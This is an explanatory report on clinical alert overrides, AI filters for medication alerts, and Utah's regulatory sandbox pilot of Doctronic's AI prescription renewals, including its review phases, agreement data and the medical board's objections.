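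Many overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians or researchers checked overrides against patients' charts and guidelines.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
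| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |
| Unsuitable for older people | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |

Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with each other, so the wide ranges probably come from differences in the hospitals' alerts and the researchers' criteria rather than from careless grading. An override rate from one hospital therefore can't show how safe overriding is at another.

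Removing trivial alerts doesn't make the remaining overrides safe. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, a high rate. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 158 (32%) inappropriate. These exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin.

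### What follows a wrong override

Few studies have tracked whether overrides harm patients, and the best evidence comes from intensive care. In *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) studied more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events. Such events were more likely after a mistaken override.

A later study by the same group, which Poly and colleagues included in their review, examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units. Reviewers judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Actual or potential adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Appropriate overrides still preceded roughly two-fifths of the events because they were much more common. A patient can be harmed even when the doctor was right to accept the risk, so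 the order may still need monitoring.

Whether alerts make patients safer overall is uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight controlled studies of interaction alerts, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly. The odds of the adverse interactions they targeted were 14% lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase.

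Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Of the 69 studies they reviewed, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing, and seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. Their review counted favourable studies across many kinds of prescribing alert, whereas Holbrook and colleagues pooled results for interaction alerts alone. Both reviews could be right if some alerts help patients but the typical interaction alert does little.

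### Overrides and alert fatigue

Doctors may override an alert because it is wrong, because they already know about the risk or because they plan to deal with it another way, yet researchers often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* followed 154 hospital patients after warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Within a week, 92% of the patients on the geriatric ward and 81% of those on the orthopaedic ward had an electrocardiogram or a change of treatment, nearly always an electrocardiogram. Doctors changed the medicines of only three patients, after electrocardiograms showed a dangerous abnormality. Counting only changed prescriptions would have made these alerts look almost useless, because it would have missed the monitoring.

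Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had defined how to measure fatigue. They recommend measuring it as a lasting fall from an established baseline in how often clinicians respond appropriately. This would separate clinicians with alert fatigue from those who never trusted a particular alert. The distinction matters because fewer alerts may help with fatigue but won't help if doctors underestimate a real danger or the warning explains it badly.

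The number of alerts probably affects how often clinicians override them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more often than those who received fewer than ten. However, the nurses assessed their own vigilance, and busier wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses. Irrelevant alerts must also contribute to overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a hospital study, found that only 7.3% of alerts were clinically appropriate. A doctor there who dismissed every alert would have been right to do so more than nine times out of ten.

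### Why a sensitive system can still be mostly wrong

A formula shows how far positive predictive value (PPV) falls when fewer patients have the problem, in other words when its prevalence is lower:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The first part of the denominator is the share of patients with a correct flag, and the second is the share with a false one. For the model in the NHS study, with a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 83.1% and a prevalence of 74.4%, the formula gives:

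PPV = (1 × 0.744) / (1 × 0.744 + 0.169 × 0.256) ≈ 94.5%

Now suppose that only 4.2% of patients had a problem. This is purely an illustration, based on the 8,326 of 200,000 patients who met one of the study's prescribing safety rules:

PPV = (1 × 0.042) / (1 × 0.042 + 0.169 × 0.958) ≈ 20%

About four in five flags would then be false, although the model would be no worse at its task. The developers would have to raise its specificity to about 95.6% for half of its flags to be correct at this prevalence.

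The 4.2% is a poor estimate of how many patients need help. It includes anyone who met a rule for at least two weeks at any time since 2020, and Normand and colleagues later found errors in two of the ten rules. The other eight identified 3,984 patients, and only about 0.14% of the population met one of them at any given moment. But a medication review looks for many problems these rules don't cover, so the true prevalence could be much higher.

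Normand and colleagues made their own population estimate from 95 patients who had met none of the rules. They adjusted the results for how often the model flagged such patients, and arrived at a much higher prevalence and better specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | Study sample | Illustration | Authors' population estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 74.4% | 4.2% | 41.5% |
| Specificity | 83.1% | 83.1% | 92.3% |
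| Correct flags | 744 | 42 | 415 |
| False flags | 43 | 162 | 45 |
| PPV | 94.5% | about 20% | 90.2% |

The paper's estimate is better suited to a general medication review, but it may be too favourable because the clinician had seen the model's answers. The model would also flag about 46% of all adults, so a practice with 10,000 adult patients would have more than 4,600 flags to read. That many could overwhelm doctors even if nine in ten were correct.

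### Showing fewer and better warnings

The simplest remedy is to tier alerts by severity, so that the software interrupts the doctor for the most dangerous combinations and shows the rest less prominently or not at all. In one study of 50,788 interaction alerts, clinicians were more likely to accept alerts with higher severity levels. The weakness of this approach is that two databases can disagree widely about which interactions count as major.

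Hospitals can also remove alert rules that rarely help. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* suggests reviewing warnings about combinations that doctors prescribe deliberately, such as aspirin with a beta-blocker for coronary artery disease. It also recommends letting staff report unnecessary alerts and telling them what happened to their reports.

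The strongest evidence for removing rules comes from a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues in nine Dutch intensive care units, cited in the review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). The units switched on only the interaction alerts that mattered in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, after adjustment for other differences. The trial measured the drugs patients received, whereas most studies of alert reduction count alerts or clicks.

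Some alerts need to be fixed rather than removed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medicines. It appeared if a doctor opened the reconciliation screen before the pharmacist had finished, so the doctor could only dismiss it, although the task was important. Showing the reminder after the pharmacist finishes would solve the problem.

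Patient-specific filters use the patient's record to decide whether a general rule applies. For example, a warning that two drugs together raise potassium matters less if yesterday's blood test was normal. Researchers at a children's hospital in Tennessee suppressed some interaction alerts and filtered others with patient data, which reduced interruptions by 40%, according to *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*. Doctors who override allergy alerts often explain that the patient has since taken the drug safely, so this is an obvious thing for a filter to check. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* investigates this approach.

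Alerts specific to a patient can be persuasive. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings for people whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with about 96% of the other alerts. Past tolerance of a drug is good evidence against an allergy, but much weaker evidence against a stomach bleed, which may come after months of use.

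Filtering alerts can also hide patients who need help for another reason. In the NHS study, the clinician disagreed with the safety rule's warning in 22 cases but found a different problem in 20 of them. Suppressing those 22 alerts would have made the rules more accurate but removed a reason to review 20 patients who needed a change.

### Models that learn from past overrides

Statistical models can learn which alerts clinicians are likely to dismiss. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital medication alerts, with reported reductions in alert burden of 14% to 90%. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and nobody had tested any of them on data from an outside hospital.

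One of the two was MedAware, a commercial system that looks for prescriptions unlike those that similar patients receive. At an Israeli hospital, it produced alerts for 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older rules. Clinicians found 85% of its alerts relevant, against 16% of the older ones. That works out to about three relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions from MedAware and 59 from the older rules. The hospital used MedAware alongside the rules. If MedAware had replaced them, doctors would have been interrupted far less often but would probably have lost most of the relevant alerts.

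*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a six-week pilot in which staff alternately switched a filter for shingles vaccination reminders on and off. With the filter on, weekly alerts fell by 42%, from 6,124 to 3,541, while vaccine orders barely changed, at 331 and 326. This is a good way to test a filter, but a missed vaccine reminder can appear again at the next visit, whereas a missed warning about methotrexate may not appear again in time.

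The main danger of training a model on past overrides is that they show what clinicians did, not what they should have done. In a study of kidney-dosing alerts by Cho and colleagues, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. For every 100 alerts, the doctors accepted about 22, rightly overrode 23 and wrongly overrode 55. A model trained on these responses would have 78 examples suggesting that the alert was useless, 55 of them mistaken. It might learn to hide kidney-dosing alerts altogether, and it would score well for doing so if it were tested against past responses.

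High sensitivity doesn't solve this problem if researchers count an alert as useful only when the user accepted it. A 2022 model in the review by Graafsma and colleagues could filter out 54% of alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that users had acted on, but the 99% doesn't cover warnings that users had wrongly ignored. The mistake also becomes harder to correct once the filter is running, because users can't show that a hidden alert was useful by accepting it.

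Developers can reduce the risk by asking pharmacists to label a sample of alerts as right or wrong, regardless of what the doctor did. They can also keep showing a random share of the alerts the model would hide, and exempt the most dangerous combinations from filtering.

A model can also propose changes to alert rules for people to approve, instead of hiding alerts itself. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) trained a model on nearly three million alerts, of which clinicians had accepted 12.3%, and used it to generate 1,727 candidate rule changes that experts could inspect. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) adds that some dismissals came from problems with workflow, education or staffing. If a warning goes to someone who cannot act on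 it, the hospital should send it to someone else, but a model that learns only from clicks may classify the warning as unnecessary.

### Language models as filters

Language models can use information that older filters cannot, such as a note explaining that a patient's "penicillin allergy" was an upset stomach. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines such notes with a drug database. HELIOT was more accurate than conventional rules on synthetic patients, but this is only a first step towards showing that it would be safe with real ones.

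The review also considers letting such a system change the allergy field. Hiding one alert affects one order, but removing an allergy from the record also prevents future warnings in every part of the hospital that uses that record. A wrong change could do harm years later, so a clinician should confirm any change with the patient first.

Language models can also help the people who maintain alert rules. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used one to summarise the comments clinicians leave when they override an alert. The risk is low, because a poor summary wastes an expert's time but does not hide a warning from a doctor.

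The case for replacing the rules with a language model is weaker. In the NHS study, the clinician confirmed 52 hazards that fixed rules had found. The model flagged all 52 patients but failed to identify the specific hazard in nine of them. A model that ranked or explained the rules' output would have received those nine hazards as input. It could still rank one of them last, so researchers should measure how often ranking puts a serious warning too low for clinicians to see, as well as how many clicks it saves.

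### Whether agents reduce the work or move it

An agent could take over some of the work that an alert creates. When a kidney warning fires, the agent could find the latest blood test, calculate whether the dose is still suitable and interrupt the doctor only if it isn't. If the doctor overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor", the agent could check a week later whether anyone had ordered the test. Fixed-rule alerts don't do this, and the follow-up would be useful because "will monitor" is such a common reason for overriding.

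But an agent can also replace many short warnings with fewer, longer messages. Few studies have measured this trade-off directly, though results from Normand and colleagues give some idea of the work involved. Their model flagged 218 of the 277 patients, and its answer was completely right for 71 of those 218. If each answer had been a draft awaiting approval, the clinician would have had to read enough of each record to judge it, then correct or reject about two-thirds of the drafts. Checking a proposed change to someone's heart medicines can take several minutes, compared with a second to dismiss a pop-up.

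When a tired doctor dismisses an alert, the order she wrote herself goes ahead, but when she approves an agent's draft without reading it, the agent's order goes ahead and it is possible that nobody has thought about that patient. High approval rates could therefore reflect automation bias as easily as good drafts.

A fall in alerts is weak evidence that an agent has reduced anyone's workload. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends monitoring how many alerts staff receive, whether they can act on them, how long they take to respond, what happens to patients afterwards, and how the burden differs between roles. For an agent, the count would also have to include drafts, messages and corrections, and the time that pharmacists and nurses spend on them, because a doctor can receive fewer alerts while a pharmacist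 receives more messages.

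## Automatic prescription renewal in Utah

With most of the systems described so far, a clinician decides whether to act on the software's output, but Utah is testing one that may eventually act without a clinician's approval. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, a company whose AI system interviews the patient by chat and recommends a renewal if it finds no problem. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

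Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah made an exception through its regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends certain rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the sandbox, signed a one-year contract with Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025. It published the contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

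Renewal can bring back an outdated dose, as with the woman's insulin, even though it looks like the easiest part of prescribing because another clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose the 76-year-old woman lived in Utah and had run out of ramipril. Under the agreement, her request would go through six steps:

1. She creates a free account and confirms that she has read a notice explaining that she is dealing with an AI system. An outside identity service checks who she is, which also stops anyone from collecting the same medicine through several accounts.
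2. She photographs the bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name is hers. If it can't, the request ends there and she receives an address for technical support.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national network with records of prescriptions and pharmacy supplies. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
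4. The AI interviews her in eight parts. It confirms the drug, dose, frequency and route, then asks what condition the drug treats, whether it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, recent changes in her health (including whether she has had the necessary blood tests), her allergies, and symptoms related to the drug or the condition.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It may not change the dose or start a new medicine.
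6. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy she chose, marked as coming from an AI system.

The patient can ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. The service costs $4, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than half an hour.

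The checks on identity, label and pharmacy records protect well against fraud and against renewing an old dose after a doctor has prescribed a new one. They are much weaker when a doctor has stopped a medicine, because stopping it creates no new prescription for the query to find. If the hospital had told the woman to stop ramipril because of her kidneys and she had forgotten, her old bottle and the pharmacy records would both support a renewal. Only the interview could reveal the problem, and it depends on her memory.

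The renewal may also leave a gap in the patient's records. Telehealth providers must usually keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but the agreement exempts the AI system from this duty, although Doctronic must log the system's decisions. The agreement also does not require Doctronic to notify the original prescriber of the renewal.

### Which medicines it can renew

The signed agreement's list of permitted medicines has 192 entries. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company had also removed all injectable drugs for safety. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital.

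Six of the woman's eight prescribed medicines are on the list. It leaves out insulin and methotrexate, two of her most dangerous drugs, but includes apixaban, ibuprofen and the amlodipine that made her ankles swell.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office writes that the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list itself contradicts this.

| Medicine on the signed list | Main use | What someone has to check |
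|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | Preventing blood clots | Kidney function and signs of bleeding |
| Levothyroxine | Underactive thyroid | Thyroid blood tests |
| Flecainide (since removed) | Irregular heart rhythm | Heart tracings and other heart disease |
| Spironolactone | Heart failure | Potassium and kidney function |
| Sacubitril with valsartan | Heart failure | Blood pressure, potassium and kidney function |
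| Prednisone | Inflammation | Blood sugar and bone density |

Software may still be suitable for renewing these medicines if it can establish that the patient has had the tests and that the results were acceptable. The interview covers the tests, but a patient may know that she had a blood test without knowing her potassium level.

Some entries are also unsuited to automatic renewal because they are for short-term use. The list includes a cough syrup, although the state describes the pilot as covering chronic conditions. It also includes ketorolac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Patients should take ketorolac tablets for no more than five days, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. The entry could refer to ketorolac eye drops instead, since the published list gives only names, uses and drug classes. A safe formulary would have to specify each drug's form, strength and longest permitted course.

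### Three phases, and what the 250 counts

The agreement moves responsibility from doctors to the software in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a doctor checks every decision afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analyzed quarterly.

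Public accounts differ on what the 250 counts. In January, Fortune reported that it applied to each category of medicine, but the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients and doesn't mention categories. According to an October 2026 version of the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally had to reach 250 filled prescriptions in total, but the state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. Each move to the second phase still needs the Office's approval.

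Doctronic's AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so no more than two groups can have reached 250. Under the original rule, the whole formulary would probably have qualified already. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the formulary, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group can advance.

However, a group can advance even if doctors have reviewed few renewals of its riskiest drug. The cardiovascular class includes dozens of medicines, and 250 renewals could be mostly for statins and common blood-pressure tablets. Even 250 correct decisions about the same drug would not rule out a rare but serious error.

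The pilot was still in the first phase around August, when Doctronic's executives spoke to Fierce Healthcare. The state's October answers mention no approval for any group to move past that phase. They give October 2026 as the end of the pilot's first year and describe any continuation as a separate decision. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests the state extended the pilot.

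Legion Health, a second company in the sandbox, must meet stricter conditions. It renews only maintenance medicines for mental health, such as antidepressants. Its system must hand the case over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Office compares the two agreements in a briefing document.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190 common drugs | Psychiatric drugs, excluding antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and controlled substances |
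| Review before sending | 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98% |
| Review of every case after sending | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 99% |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample |

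Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists matching doctors' decisions as a benchmark but sets no passing score. The Office can refuse to let the pilot advance, but it has to decide what score is good enough after seeing the results.

### What the reviewing doctors found

When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was a study of 500 telehealth urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, according to the proposal attached to the agreement. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which covered new complaints rather than renewals, so the pilot's own data are more relevant.

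In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, as TechTarget reports in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, that figure counts every recommended renewal that at least one of two doctors approved. The first doctor approved 91 out of every 100. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was appropriate without it, which added six more.

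The better measure of agreement is 91%. The second opinion could only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the 91 renewals that the first doctor had approved. A second doctor might have questioned some of those too. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold, though Legion's medicines are a narrower group and may be easier to judge.

The 91% also covers only recommended renewals. Including escalations, the first doctor agreed with the AI in about 85 of every 100 cases:

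| What the AI did | The first doctor's view | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

Unnecessary escalations take up a doctor's time but rarely hurt the patient, so a new system should make more of them than wrong approvals. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. The Office said it was in no hurry for that change. A retuned system might approve the nine cases that were escalated unnecessarily, but it might also approve some of the 19 that needed a doctor, and the earlier reviews would not show how often.

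The doctors who produced these figures worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor would probably both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The figures show how well the AI applies medical judgement to the information from its interview, but are much weaker evidence of whether the interview found everything that mattered.

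Some disagreement is also normal among doctors. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, the State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a system that may replace one doctor's judgement, if the doctors being compared have enough information to decide well.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, there were 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Among the reviewed renewals, 13 raised safety concerns and two doctors disagreed with the AI on each.

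Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the five-month data, probably because the two figures have different denominators. The 72% seems to cover only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the 2,317 would also include people who gave up, failed the identity or label check, or asked for a medicine that isn't on the list.

If nearly all the completed renewals were reviewed, 13 is a little over 2% of them, close to the 3% that neither doctor accepted in the earlier data. A doctor can stop such a renewal in the first phase, but in the second phase the patient might already have the tablets by the time the two doctors disagree with the AI. Reviews would therefore have to happen within days, yet the agreement sets no deadline for them.

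Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking Doctronic's figures for the state. They don't work for the company, but Nonalgorithmic points out that they aren't official auditors. They could test the interview properly by comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its system and a doctor disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

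The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. Doctronic has to report harm that it learns about, but a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on an unsuitable dose may never connect this with a renewal or tell the company. A doctor also approved every renewal, so the record so far reflects the AI with a doctor's review, not the AI alone.

### The medical board's case for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after its launch. It argued mainly that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

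In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, said the board had effectively been told it had no say. According to the report, none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The American College of Physicians later urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective.

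The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to review the data and help assess future proposals.

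The reply gives a good reason not to stop the first phase, in which patients have much the same protection as with an ordinary telehealth service. It doesn't answer the board's objection to renewals without a doctor, which are the purpose of the pilot. The promise to cancel is also hard to assess, since the agreement doesn't define what would count as missing a benchmark.

The board described how renewals should be done, but many fall short of that. The Office points out that a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little time to check each patient's recent tests. The AI's eight-part interview may well be more thorough than such a review. Neither side had evidence on this, because the pilot has no comparison group of ordinary renewals judged by the same reviewers. Such a comparison would help settle the dispute, especially if the reviewers didn't know which renewals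 came from the AI.

### Whether the system needs the patient's record

Critics also objected that the AI had no access to the patient's electronic health record. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, said that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The Office accepts much of this in its memorandum of 6 May. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have supplied, whereas a health record may contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, past drug reactions and letters explaining why a hospital stopped a medicine. It may also contain a diagnosis that the patient doesn't mention, such as a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an antidepressant because the drug can trigger mania.

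The Office then considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a medicine only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one or the other on the first or second visit, but a patient who declines can still get the renewal and is asked why.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

It recommended option B, arguing mainly that other parts of the health system already work without full records. Emergency departments often treat patients they have never seen, and telehealth doctors renew medicines for people whose records they can't open. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine based on the pharmacy's own records, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied.

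But these comparisons are imperfect, even according to the memorandum. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Missing information also matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's service is for. An emergency refill gives a patient time to reach her doctor, while repeated Doctronic renewals can take the place of seeing one. The agreement allows only a "limited number" of refills before a patient has to see a clinician, but doesn't specify the number.

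The Office also worried that option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. This concern seems overstated, because option A would offer them a free appointment instead. It would exclude only people who had no retrievable record and declined the appointment. The Office could reasonably want to help those people too, but there are probably far fewer of them.

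Its two reasons for thinking that option A would add little safety are even weaker. The first is that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, but the signed list includes some of these drugs. The second is that a doctor reviews every renewal, but once a group enters the second phase, doctors no longer review every renewal before the medicine is sent. Option B may be adequate while doctors approve each renewal. For later phases, the case for requiring a record or an appointment is much stronger, at least for medicines that need blood tests.

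The memorandum goes some way towards this by proposing extra conditions for certain drugs:

| Medicine | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, newly started painkillers and planned procedures before each refill; a 30-day first supply; current laboratory results on file; a doctor's visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
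| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test for salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill; a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These rules are much more specific than the original agreement, and the laboratory requirement for anticoagulants is effectively a concession to the critics. But levothyroxine and sacubitril with valsartan have no such requirement. Under the memorandum, the system asks patients on apixaban whether they have *recently started* taking painkillers. The woman could truthfully answer no, because she has taken ibuprofen for a long time. The system would then have to find it through the general question about her other medicines.

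The state's presentation to the board lists better requirements for records and continuity of care among its improvements to the pilot. However, the October answers about changes to the contract mention only the new way of counting to 250 and the two removed medicines, so it is unclear how much of the memorandum binds Doctronic.

### Benefits claimed and benefits measured

The strongest argument for automatic renewal is that people who run out of tablets often stop taking them. Doctronic's founders cite 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. The Office cites the same death figure and adds that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It expects people in rural areas and those without a regular doctor to benefit most.

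A renewal service can address only part of the problem these figures describe. Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and the $4 service doesn't cover the medicine itself. Other people stop because of side effects or because they don't think they need the drug. Many of Doctronic's users would also have got a renewal another way, perhaps a few days later.

After three months, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had put safety first and scheduled most outcome measures for later. It had received favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock access, service in several languages and more thorough history-taking. Some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient's prescription had expired. Pavelle says many users come back for a second or third medicine, which is good evidence that they like the service but not that they take their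 medicines more regularly.

Use has also been lower than the company hoped. Oskowitz told Fortune in January that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year, but it received 2,317 requests in nine months. The system can't save doctors' time as promised in the first phase, because a doctor still reviews every renewal and sometimes a second doctor does too.

The state could measure the main benefit, fewer gaps in people's supply of medication, using pharmacy records, which it can probably obtain. Researchers could compare the gaps among people offered the service with those among similar people who weren't. They would also need to count missed blood tests and doctor's visits, because automatic renewal could make it easier to skip appointments at which a clinician would have changed the prescription.

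### Later pilots and first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026, before these questions were answered. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reported new pilots for prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth. August AI joined Doctronic and Legion in renewing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness received permission to assess patients and guide them through exercises.

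The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes furthest because its AI can diagnose mild or moderate acne and issue a first prescription. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes this as the first state-regulated path of its kind. The system may choose only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

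The Office has set clearer conditions for this pilot than it did for Doctronic. Two doctors licensed in Utah must independently approve every prescription before it goes out. Nolla can apply to move to weekly retrospective review only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no failure to stop when a safety rule required it. Later, doctors must check at least 10% of cases each month. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

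The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, but the ban on missed safety stops may protect patients better than a threshold a few points higher would, because an agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous mistakes equally.

The danger of an AI prescription depends at least as much on the drug, and on what the system knows about the patient, as on whether the prescription is new. For a first prescription, the AI also has to make the diagnosis, which it can get wrong. But a wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation or fail to work, while an unsuitable renewal of apixaban can cause a fatal bleed. The Office has about 40 further proposals to consider, and says outside evaluators will examine new ones before it approves them.

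## Preparing and dispensing medicines in the pharmacy

When Utah's AI system renews a prescription, a pharmacy still has to prepare and label the medicine. Pharmacies automated parts of this work long ago, and AI now does some of the reading, typing and checking. According to research cited in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), an average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and errors affect roughly 1.5% of prescriptions. At that rate, an average pharmacy would make about 18 errors a week.

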